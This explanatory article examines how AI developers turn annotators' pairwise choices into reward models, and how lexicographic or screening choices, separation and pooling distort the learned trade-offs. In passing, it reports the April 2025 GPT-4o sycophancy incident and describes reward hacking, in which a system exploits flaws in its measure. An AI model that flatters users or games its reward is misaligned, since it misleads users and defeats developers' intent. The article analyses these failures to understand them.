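# Eliciting human preferences for AI training: screening on the top priority versus weighing full trade-offs

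## What does it mean to weigh trade-offs, and where does AI training ask people to do it?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by presenting them with options and recording their answers. Economists, market researchers and health researchers have long used it in surveys about commuting, consumer goods and medical care. AI developers use it too, because many of the qualities they want from a system, such as clear explanations or the right degree of caution, can't be checked against a list of correct answers. They ask people to compare the system's outputs and then train the system on the results.

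The outputs in such a comparison usually differ in several ways. Some people weigh the advantages of each output against those of the other, while others choose based only on the feature they care about most. The statistical models behind AI training generally assume that people weigh the advantages of both outputs. When people do not, developers may train a system towards a priority that nobody holds.

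### From a pick to a trained system

The standard method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe how it runs. Developers begin with a language model that can already predict text and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote as examples. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness nobody can write down the one correct answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. So developers next show a prompt and two answers to an annotator, a person whose judgements train or evaluate an AI system, and the annotator picks the better answer. (The wider word is respondent, which takes in anyone who answers questions of this kind, in a travel survey for instance.)

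Developers then fit a reward model to the picks. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced so that it gives each answer a single score. They adjust it until the answers annotators picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. Most versions use the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the chance of a pick to the difference between the two scores. An optimisation algorithm then changes the original language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the picks. The best-known method of this type, direct preference optimisation, uses the same picks and so depends just as much on what they mean.

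Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a pair from PRISM, a public collection of human judgements on AI answers. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies with only a name, Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check the latest sources. The answers differ in accuracy, length and how much they hedge, and a person's choice between them doesn't show which difference decided it.

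Annotators sometimes do more than pick the better answer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert shows an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models, which let annotators mark how much better one answer was. He says almost everyone reduces such judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The resulting score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with any bias the interface introduced.

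Reward models have changed since the early systems, but they still learn from human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes a generative reward model, a language model that learns to judge pairs of answers and predict which one people preferred. NVIDIA trained it on human preference datasets and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this data and Nemotron 3 Nano's length adjustment, with a bonus for concise answers of good quality. In that system, engineers rather than annotators set part of the trade-off between brevity and other qualities. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) applies the approach more narrowly, turning annotators' judgements of paired responses into a reward for training AI agents to respect privacy.

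### Two answers, and several ways to choose between them

The elicitation task is everything that surrounds a person's choice: the question, the options, the layout and the response format. It often specifies what people should consider but not how to balance it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that accompanies Lambert's course, reprints a well-known prompt for AI judges, whose instructions resemble those for human annotators. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider and rules out length, but it doesn't specify how much depth would make up for a lapse in accuracy.

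Features such as accuracy and depth are attributes, and the value that an attribute takes in a particular option is its level. Take two answers to a question with six parts:

| Attribute | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0 | 1 |
| Parts of the question covered | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Reading time | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

Suppose an annotator considers one error as bad as covering two fewer parts, and two extra minutes of reading as bad as covering one fewer. These exchange rates, which economists call marginal rates of substitution, are how much of one attribute a person would give up for a unit of another. Answer B covers four more parts than A. Two of those make up for the error and one makes up for the longer read, so B comes out one part ahead and the annotator picks it. Weighing means choosing this way, letting enough of one attribute make up for a shortfall in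 another. Choice researchers call this a compensatory choice.

Weighing trade-offs can also lead to A. An annotator with the same patience for reading who thinks an error outweighs more than three parts will pick A after considering everything in the table.

An annotator who follows a lexicographic rule also picks A. This annotator compares the options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break a tie. The rule is named after the way dictionaries order words, by the first letter and then by the second only when the first letters match. If errors matter most, A wins because it has none and B has one. Even if B covered sixty parts of a longer question and took ten seconds to read, this annotator would still have to pick A. No amount of coverage would compensate for the error, so the annotator has no exchange rate between errors and coverage, as *Identifying and analysing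 dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* points out in a study of health-care choices.

Screening means rejecting options that fail on one or a few attributes before, or instead of, comparing the rest. An annotator who rejects every answer with an error has only A left. Another may reject only answers with more than two errors, which keeps both A and B, and then weigh them and choose B. Screening also differs from the lexicographic rule when every answer has errors. If one answer has one error and another has two, the lexicographic rule selects the first, whereas a ban on errors rejects both without choosing between them.

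Choices that look lexicographic are common in surveys. The health-care study asked parents and guardians of young children about family doctors' services at night and at weekends. Going by choices alone, 58% of the 3,891 respondents had a dominant preference for a doctor who seemed to listen, 10% for a short wait and about 7% for a doctor from their own practice. But some of them had not ranked the attribute that dominated their choices as the most important when asked directly, and the paper's overall figure for dominant preferences is 45%. The difference shows how much the count can depend on whether a researcher looks only at choices. The percentages do not carry over to annotators who judge AI answers, because these respondents were judging medical services.

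### One pick, three explanations

Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, use "lexicographic answering" to describe only the observed pattern of answers, regardless of its cause. The same caution applies to the two answers above, because an annotator can pick A for at least three reasons.

An annotator may have a settled priority, such as holding that no gain in coverage excuses a mistake about the dose of a drug. Neither more time nor a more generous alternative would then change the pick. Killi and colleagues consider a threshold version more realistic than the textbook one. In the threshold version, the person refuses to trade until the crucial attribute reaches an acceptable level, then trades freely. They cite a study of stated travel choices in which safety worked mainly as such a threshold, while travel time and tolls mattered more once people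 were trading.

The pick may also come from a shortcut. Late in a long session, an annotator may compare only the error counts, even though the same person would have judged B the better answer after a minute's thought. This is lexicographic simplification, which means answering by a lexicographic rule to save effort when one would accept trade-offs on reflection. It may be a sensible use of limited time if the rule usually gives a tolerable result, but the pick then does not reflect what the annotator thinks about errors and coverage.

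The annotator may also have weighed everything and decided that B's extra coverage didn't make up for its error and length. Suppose they would accept both only if B covered at least seven more parts of the question than A. B covers four more, which is the most any answer could add, because A already covers two of the six. This annotator is willing to trade but will still pick the error-free answer every time in a task like this one. In the travel surveys that Killi and colleagues analysed, the levels offered usually lay within 25% of the respondent's normal trip. A commuter who wanted a much larger fare cut before accepting a slower journey never saw one, and so chose the fastest option throughout.

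Killi and colleagues concluded that poor terms were the main cause of lexicographic answering in their three Norwegian surveys of more than 2,200 respondents in total. They could not rule out simplification, and they relied in part on the reasons respondents gave after choosing, when people may rationalise. Recent health research also suggests that not every odd answer is a shortcut. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* (2025) gave 201 respondents a series of choices with built-in checks. Of the 34 who failed a check, 38% to 42%, only about a dozen people, gave reasons other than simplifying or ignoring an attribute. Neither study asked people to judge AI outputs, but those judgements are ambiguous in the same way, and resolving the ambiguity takes further questions or different options.

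### What training does with a misread pick

In a travel survey, misreading a respondent's choice distorts an estimate of what commuters value. In AI training, the estimate also shapes answers to questions that no annotator saw. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that a reward model trained on a comparatively small amount of human feedback can score any output on demand. Optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs that score well.

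Suppose most annotators pick A, and the reward model learns to penalise errors heavily and give little credit for coverage. A system can then easily score well by saying less, since each further statement could be wrong. If the annotators had a settled priority on avoiding errors, this is what they asked for. If they took a shortcut, users now get thin answers that the annotators themselves would have rejected on reflection. If they weighed the trade-off and found that B added too little coverage to justify its error and extra reading, the reward model ranks A and B correctly but may go wrong on a twelve-part question. A full answer there could cover ten more parts for the same single error and the same extra reading, which the annotator who wanted seven would gladly accept.

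Developers seldom check which of these cases applies. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says that the field has widely, and often unconsciously, assumed that annotators' labels follow the standard choice model when building its reward models.

An incident at OpenAI shows what can happen when developers misread a training signal, although that signal came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rather than a choice between two answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on this feedback. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. It also said that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that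 it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither source suggests that users had judged the answers on a single attribute. But the incident does illustrate the gap between a reaction in the moment and a considered judgement, which lexicographic simplification also creates.

### Kidneys, cars and food donations

Systems other than chatbots also learn from people's choices. Researchers have asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and have asked the people involved in a food-donation service how it should balance efficiency against fairness. Others have collected views on which patient should receive a donated kidney, so that an allocation algorithm can reflect those views. These tasks state the attributes of each option explicitly, which makes it easier to see how people use them.

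In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public about which patients should receive a kidney. Each participant compared pairs of patients on six features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents and the time already spent on the waiting list. In hard cases, eight participants gave one feature as the reason for their decision, while four added up points for each patient. Several participants ignored small differences. For example, one ignored a two-year gap in waiting time and decided on life expectancy.

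Participants who gave a single reason for their choice could have reached it in different ways. One put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close, which sounds like a settled priority with some tolerance built in. Another called the case really difficult and said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years", which looks more like a way out of a hard decision. A third felt that the pros and cons of the two patients cancelled out and used waiting time to break the tie, so that feature decided the choice only after some weighing. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common each pattern is, and people do not always know why they chose as they did. Still, a dataset that held only the choices would not show these differences.

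Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, argue that the usual models miss such habits. Some of the people interviewed about allocating kidneys cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and a model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent cannot represent that. Cousins and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen model can lead to badly wrong inferences about what people value and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing what people want.

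Asking people outright for their exchange rates may not avoid the problem, because they may be unable to give them. Near the end of the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five decision strategies and asked how well each matched their own. Many chose the strategy of giving every feature a weight and adding up the weights. In the discussion that followed, they could say which features weighed more than others, but they could not give precise weights.

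## What does a reward model learn when people screen instead of weighing?

A reward model has to supply the precise weights that the people interviewed about kidney allocation could not give. Fitting one means finding the weights that would have made people's choices likely, which requires an assumption about how people choose.

If annotators weigh the options as the model assumes, the fitted weights recover the trade-offs they make. If they screen instead, fitting still produces weights, but some of them reflect the range of answers in the task or the software settings more than what the annotators care about.

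### Value plus noise

The assumption goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's judgement of an option varies from one occasion to the next. Each option has an average value plus random noise, which Thurstone took to be normally distributed, and the person picks the option with the higher total at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the same equations describe people with fixed but differing tastes, if a researcher draws people at random and asks each of them once, so the noise can represent either one person's inconsistency or disagreement between people.

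In 1959 Duncan Luce started instead from a rule about odds, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee when only those two are on offer, they should still choose tea twice as often as coffee when juice is added. The rule implies that each option can be assigned a positive number, and that the chance of choosing an option is its number divided by the total for everything on offer.

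McFadden connected the two approaches. If the disturbances are independent and all follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, then choices in a random utility model obey Luce's formula. No other distribution of independent, identical disturbances gives that result. (McFadden calls the distribution Weibull.)

For two options the algebra is short. Write d for the value of A minus the value of B. A wins if B's noise is smaller than A's noise plus d. When A's noise is x, the chance of this is exp(−e^−(x+d)). Averaging over every possible x, with the Gumbel density e^−x · exp(−e^−x) and the substitution t = e^−x, leaves the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^−d)) over all positive t, which gives

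P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

This is the logistic function. The formula for any number of options is the multinomial logit, and its version for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, set out the same steps for language models and show that direct preference optimisation is based on the same formula.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives can give implausible predictions when two options are nearly identical. McFadden imagines people who split evenly between a bicycle and a pony. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, Luce's formula gives each option a third of the choices. Common sense suggests that half the people would still choose the pony and the rest would divide between the bicycles. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, soon after Luce published.

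The Bradley-Terry model keeps a version of the same restriction even when annotators see only two answers at a time, because it requires odds to multiply. If annotators pick A over C at odds of 3 to 1, and C over B at 2 to 1, the model puts A over B at 6 to 1 whether or not anyone compared them. Reward models depend on this to rank answers that nobody compared directly.

### How coefficients become exchange rates

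Take again answers A (no errors, two of six parts, one minute) and B (one error, all six parts, three minutes). Suppose an annotator who doesn't mind length much values answers like this:

value = −1.0 × errors + 0.5 × parts − 0.1 × minutes

A scores 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and B scores −1.0 + 3.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. The difference is 0.8, so the annotator picks B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. The other 31% of the time the annotator picks A, and those picks count as noise in the model.

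One more error lowers the value by 1.0, and two more parts raise it by 1.0, so this annotator would give up two parts to avoid one error. That number is the ratio of the two coefficients, 1.0 / 0.5. Economists most often use such a ratio to calculate willingness to pay, which lecture slides for NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* define as an attribute's coefficient divided by the coefficient on income.

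The ratio means more than either coefficient alone. An annotator with the same priorities who chose more consistently would have all three coefficients doubled and would pick B 83% of the time, but would still count two parts as equal to one error. The absolute level of a score has no meaning. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chance of a pick depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves that chance unchanged.

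Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. With listed attributes, this is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard reward model training likewise maximizes the likelihood of a two-option logit.

### Fitting someone who never trades

Now suppose an annotator follows a lexicographic rule. They always choose the answer with fewer errors, use coverage to break ties, and use reading time to break any ties that remain. The answers in the task have 0 to 3 errors, cover 0 to 6 parts and take 1 to 5 minutes to read.

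A weighted sum can reproduce this rule perfectly, even though the annotator isn't weighing anything. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, prove that this happens exactly when the weight on each attribute, times the smallest step between its levels, exceeds the most that all the less important attributes could contribute together. If minutes have a weight of −1, reading time can shift the value by at most 4, so a weight of 5 on parts is enough for one extra part to outweigh any difference in time. Parts and minutes together can shift the value by at most 5 × 6 + 4 = 34, so a weight of −35 on errors is enough for one error to outweigh any difference in both. Clock times work the same way when converted to seconds, because an hour counts for 3,600 and the minutes and seconds after it add up to at most 3,599.

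A weight of −350 on errors would reproduce the rule as well as −35 does, but the apparent exchange rate would be seventy parts for an error instead of seven. The picks show only that the annotator wouldn't accept one more error for six more parts, the largest gain possible in this task. Kohli and Jedidi therefore warn against reading such weights as the worth of each attribute, which is how market researchers read ordinary survey estimates.

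The overall size of the weights is also a problem. With weights of −35, 5 and −1, the closest comparisons differ by a single point, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.73, although the annotator makes that choice every time. Multiplying all the weights by five raises the probability to 0.993, and multiplying by ten raises it to 0.99995. Each increase improves the fit, but the fit is never perfect because a logistic curve never reaches 1. The model assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen, which lecture notes from the University of Chicago (2023) list as Luce's second axiom. An annotator who follows a rule without exception violates this assumption by never choosing the losing option.

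Statisticians call this separation. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) recounts Albert and Anderson's 1984 proof that a logistic regression has at least one infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated. Collecting more data helps if the separation arose by chance. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on dose-finding trials, simulated a treatment with no effect and found separation in 18% of samples of 49, 3% of samples of 98 and no samples of 490. But if an annotator always follows a lexicographic rule, the data will be separated however many comparisons are collected.

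Software usually avoids infinite weights by penalising large ones, and the penalty then determines which weights it finds. If the task includes every possible pair and the software penalises the squares of the weights, the weights approach the proportions 35 to 5 to 1 as the penalty gets lighter, because those are the smallest weights that separate every pair by at least one point. A developer would conclude that the annotator treats one error as equal to seven parts. If the same annotator had judged questions with up to twelve parts, the developer would have concluded that one error equals thirteen.

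Other fitting methods fail differently. Kohli and Jedidi simulated lexicographic choices of computers, with some mistakes added, and analysed them with LINMAP, a standard method for estimating a linear model from rankings. In most cases it gave zero weight to every attribute but one, even though the lower-priority attributes had decided ties.

If the annotator screens on errors but weighs coverage against reading time, the reward model can still learn the trade-off between those two. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that an analyst can set aside the separated observations and estimate the other coefficients from the rest. Here, the rest are the pairs with equal numbers of errors. They show how many minutes an extra part is worth, but not how many parts an error is worth. If the annotator applies a strict rule to all three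 attributes, no pairs remain that would reveal a trade-off.

When people almost always pick one option over another, the model's predictions about other pairs also become unstable. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) consider options X, Y and Z, where people pick X over Z 99% of the time and Z over Y 2% of the time. Two training runs might produce models that put the first figure at 99.99% and 98.01%, less than two percentage points apart. If both models keep the 2% figure, multiplying the odds gives a 99.5% chance that people pick X over Y in one model and a 50% chance in the other. (The paper prints 96% for the higher figure, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) This result is derived mathematically from the Bradley-Terry model, not from annotators' data.

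### Attributes without steps

Kohli and Jedidi's condition requires a smallest possible difference in the top attribute. Errors are counted in whole numbers, so a large enough weight on one error can outweigh all the lower-priority attributes combined. If the top attribute were a severity that could take any value between 0 and 1, two answers could differ in severity by an arbitrarily small amount, and no finite weight would always be large enough.

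A more elaborate formula wouldn't help either. Economists have known this at least since Debreu published on the question in 1954. Suppose severity and coverage can both take any value between 0 and 1. At each level of severity, compare an answer that covers nothing with one that covers everything. The second must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different severities can't overlap, because the rule ranks every answer with lower severity above every answer with higher severity. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such set of scores exists.

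In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) attribute the difficulty to marginal differences. A strict rule requires a barely perceptible gain in the top attribute to outweigh any loss elsewhere, and few people would insist on that. The problem doesn't arise when options differ by clear steps, as phones with 64 or 128 gigabytes do. Goswami and colleagues also distinguish a lexicographic preference from a dominant one, where the person cares about only one attribute. A dominant preference needs no special treatment, since a score such as "minus the severity" already represents it.

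### What happens when developers pool annotators

Developers usually fit a reward model to choices pooled from many people. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states the standard assumption that each annotator has their own values, and that the chance a randomly drawn annotator prefers an answer is the average of the individual annotators' chances.

Suppose that 60% of annotators weigh answers with the coefficients above and that 40% screen on errors, then look at coverage. (These shares are invented for illustration.) The first group picks B 69% of the time and the second group never does, so B wins 0.6 × 0.69, or 41%, of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to this pair gives A the higher score, by about 0.35, although most annotators lean towards B. A comes out ahead even if only 28% of annotators screen on errors.

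A received more picks, but the two groups don't count equally. People who weigh the trade-offs sometimes pick A by chance, which dilutes their support for B, while people who screen pick A every time. If the first group had also been perfectly consistent, B would have won 60% to 40%. The Bradley-Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference, and a simple rule is easier to apply consistently than a difficult judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this kind of pooling can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, someone who slightly prefers B would gain influence by always picking B.

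Pooling also breaks the rule that odds multiply. We can add an answer C, which is A with an error inserted: one error, two parts, one minute.

| Comparison | Annotators who weigh | Annotators who screen | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 73% | 100% | 84% |
| B over C | 86% | 100% | 91% |
| B over A | 69% | 0% | 41% |

B beats C at odds of about 10.7 to 1, and A beats C at about 5.2 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B should then beat A at roughly 2 to 1, or 67% of the time, but it wins only 41% of the time. No set of three scores fits all three rows, so the fitted model can only approximate them.

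Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences people's picks but is missing from the model's inputs, including differences in how people reach decisions. They prove that with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the compromise is a set of fitted scores that ranks options by Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others in the pool. A wins 71% of its comparisons with B and C on average, and B wins 66% of its comparisons with A and C, so A ranks first.

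That order depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool also includes an answer D that is slightly worse than B, with one error, five parts and three minutes. A beats D 66% of the time, and B beats D 77% of the time. The averages become 69% for A and 70% for B, which puts B first, even though the annotators' preferences between A and B haven't changed. A developer who samples several long answers for each prompt could therefore get a different ranking from one who samples mostly short ones, even with the same annotators.

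The fitted scores can also contradict the comparisons they came from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups. People favour one group on balance when they compare answers across groups, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give that group the lower average. The preferences are artificial and the paper doesn't attribute them to screening, but the example shows what can happen when no set of scores fits the comparisons.

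### Optimising past the answers that people compared

A system trained on the picks of the annotator with the lexicographic rule might later get a question with twelve parts. It can give a clean answer that covers two parts in one minute, or an answer with one error that covers all twelve in three minutes. Under the weights of −35 per error, 5 per part and −1 per minute, the clean answer scores 9 and the full one 22. If the weight on errors is −350 instead, the full answer scores −293. Both reward models fit every pick the annotator made, but only the one with −350 would train a system to give the clean answer, as the annotator's rule requires.

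The size of the scores matters as well as their order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best system under a penalty for moving away from the original model. The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model gives answers like A and B equally often, and the pooled reward model puts A ahead by 0.35. With β at 1, the trained system gives A 59% of the time, which matches the annotators' picks. With β at 0.1, it gives A 97% of the time. It then almost never gives B, the answer most annotators leaned towards, even though A's lead was modest and came from a minority's consistency.

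Without any penalty, the system gives only its top-scoring answer. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse and stress the loss to people with minority preferences, though in the example above the majority loses out. When the picks are separated, the data don't fix the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the penalty loses its usual meaning too.

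Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness in another form. Its training loss keeps falling as the system becomes less likely to produce a rejected answer, so when annotators always reject an answer, the loss sets no stopping point. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative, identity preference optimisation, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers and penalises going beyond it. This gives training a stopping point, but the designer chooses the margin, so it doesn't reflect how much the annotators cared.

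### Reward models that read text

A neural reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input, rather than a table of errors, parts and minutes. It converts them into a long list of numbers and combines those numbers into a score. Liu, Shi and Sun report that, among older models, the list has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. If the conversion is fixed, the last step is again a logistic regression, but on unnamed features.

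The same divergence occurs in reward models, and more easily. If there are fewer comparisons than features, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce every pick, even when annotators were inconsistent. Developers have far more comparisons than features, but they usually train the whole network rather than only the last step, which gives it more freedom to fit individual picks. The gap between two scores then depends partly on how long training runs and how strongly developers restrain it.

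Pooling also carries over, though less precisely. A network flexible enough to score each answer separately would reproduce the 41% calculation if many people judged the same pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their Borda result for a model that can assign any score to any option, which a particular network only approximates. When each pair gets a single judgement, the network has to pool judgements across similar pairs, so the result also depends on which pairs it treats as similar. Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that direct preference optimisation replaces an explicit score with an implicit one and still doesn't specify whose preferences count.

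The linear model's exact weights do not carry over to a neural network, which needn't add up attributes in fixed proportions. A network can penalise a first error heavily and a second one lightly, or penalise errors only in medical answers, so there may be no single exchange rate between attributes. It can also represent a lexicographic rule without a weight of −35 on any attribute. This flexibility makes its behaviour outside the range of the comparisons harder to predict than that of a linear model, which continues in a straight line.

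Debreu's impossibility result doesn't apply to texts either. Any text is a finite string of characters, so all possible texts could be put in one numbered list. Scores can represent any consistent ranking of the items on such a list, though training may not find them.

A reward model also has to infer what annotators screened on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry training tends to produce models that reward surface features shared by preferred answers, such as politeness or detail, even where they are irrelevant. Annotators who screen on errors could create a similar problem with length. If the error-free answers in the data are mostly short, a model that is poor at detecting errors can match most of the annotators' choices by rewarding brevity. It would then give a high score to a short, wrong answer, even though these annotators would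 always have chosen a correct answer over it.

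## Which shortcuts do people take when options differ in many ways?

Most shortcuts that psychologists and market researchers have described are looser than the strict lexicographic rule. People overlook small differences, stop at the first option that is good enough, or count advantages without considering their size. Researchers have studied these habits in choices involving gambles, laptops, medical services and kidney patients. None of the results in this section come from people judging AI outputs.

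### Going through the attributes in order

In the earlier example, answer A has no errors, covers two of six parts and takes one minute to read, while answer B has one error, covers all six parts and takes three minutes. An annotator who follows the lexicographic rule picks A if errors or reading time matters most and B if coverage does, however small the difference on that attribute.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a version with some tolerance, the lexicographic semiorder, in which a person treats two options as tied on an attribute unless the difference exceeds a threshold. In Tversky's example, an employer wants the brighter applicant but knows that intelligence tests are imprecise, so ignores gaps of less than three points and hires the more experienced applicant. An annotator might likewise put errors first but ignore a difference of one error, perhaps because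 it is often hard to tell whether a doubtful claim is wrong. This annotator would then compare coverage and pick B.

The tolerance can make choices circular. Imagine three equally long answers with 0, 1 and 2 errors that cover 2, 4 and 6 parts, respectively. The annotator picks the one-error answer over the clean one, and the two-error answer over the one-error one, both times for the extra coverage. But the annotator picks the clean answer over the two-error one because the gap in errors is too big to ignore. No set of scores can reproduce these picks. If the annotator judges each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three scores are equal. It then gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being picked, even though the annotator never hesitated.

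Take-the-best, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed, has similar steps, but people use it to guess a fact, such as which of two cities has more people. They check clues in order of how often each one points to the right answer, and base their guess on the first clue that differs between the cities. An annotator could use the same method to guess which of two answers is more accurate. If a cited source seems the best clue, and only answer A has one, the annotator picks A without checking the claims in either answer.

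### Cut-offs and counts

In elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, a person removes options one feature at a time until one option is left. The online explainer *Elimination by aspects* describes a traveller who first drops every hotel with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach and finally by guest reviews. In Tversky's original version, the order is partly random. At each step the person picks a desirable feature, or aspect, with a probability that depends on its importance, and drops every option that lacks it.

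For two options, this leads to a simple formula, which the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give for an earlier model by Frank Restle. Aspects that both options share don't affect the choice, so the chance of choosing A is the total weight of the aspects that only A has, divided by the total weight of the aspects that only one option has. Suppose an annotator gives a weight of 3 to being free of errors, 2 to covering at least five parts, and 1 to taking at most two minutes. Only A has the first and third aspects, and only B has the second, so the annotator picks A with probability (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 4/6, or about 67%. An analyst who saw only these picks could easily mistake them for noisy weighing, although the annotator decides each time on a single aspect.

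Elimination by aspects also avoids the problem with the pony and the two bicycles. The second bicycle shares nearly all its aspects with the first, so the two bicycles split the choices that a single bicycle would have received, and people still choose the pony half the time.

People can also set cut-offs on several attributes at once. Under Herbert Simon's satisficing rule, which he described in 1955, a person looks at options one at a time and takes the first that passes every cut-off. Suppose an annotator's cut-offs are at most one error, at least two parts and at most three minutes. Both answers pass, so the annotator picks whichever appears first and need not read the other. If the annotator demands at least four parts, only B passes. If they also insist on no errors, neither passes, and they can't use the rule to choose.

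Tallying means counting the attributes on which each option is better. A has fewer errors and takes less time, while B covers more, so A wins by two attributes to one. A would still win if it were only one second faster. A related rule, equal weights, uses the amounts but treats every attribute as equally important. If errors range from 0 to 3, parts from 0 to 6 and minutes from 1 to 5, and each attribute earns between 0 and 1 point, A gets 1 + 0.33 + 1 = 2.33 and B gets 0.67 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.17.

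Choosing the answer that is better on more attributes can also produce cycles. Suppose answer A has no errors and covers 4 parts in 5 minutes, B has 1 error and covers 2 parts in 1 minute, and C has 2 errors and covers 6 parts in 3 minutes. A beats B on errors and coverage, B beats C on errors and time, and C beats A on coverage and time.

| Rule | What the person ignores | Can it produce cycles? |
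|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Later attributes; the size of the deciding difference | No |
| Lexicographic semiorder | Later attributes; differences within the tolerance | Yes |
| Take-the-best | Later clues; how strongly the deciding clue points | Not with yes-or-no clues |
| Elimination by aspects | Later aspects; how far an option passes or misses a cut-off | Not if the order and cut-offs stay fixed |
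| Satisficing | Options after the first acceptable one; how far an option passes or misses a cut-off | Yes, if the order of display changes |
| Tallying | Importance; the size of every difference | Yes |
| Equal weights | Importance | No |

### Do people really choose in cycles?

In one of two experiments, Tversky asked students to choose between gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He printed the payoffs as numbers but showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. He expected some students to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by probability, which would give them circular preferences. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, 8 did so in a preliminary session, and he tested those 8 over five weeks, repeating each pair 20 times. Five of them made circular choices too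 regularly for chance to be a likely explanation. One student described the rule almost exactly but said he did not think it would lead to inconsistent choices.

In the other experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students after a first session and built sets of applicants around each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the possible triples formed cycles, compared with the 20% expected from random inconsistency alone. The instruction that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable may have encouraged this result.

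Tversky chose the participants and options to produce cycles, so these experiments show that cycles can happen but don't measure how often they do. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. According to Goswami and colleagues, more recent experiments have not conclusively supported these cycles.

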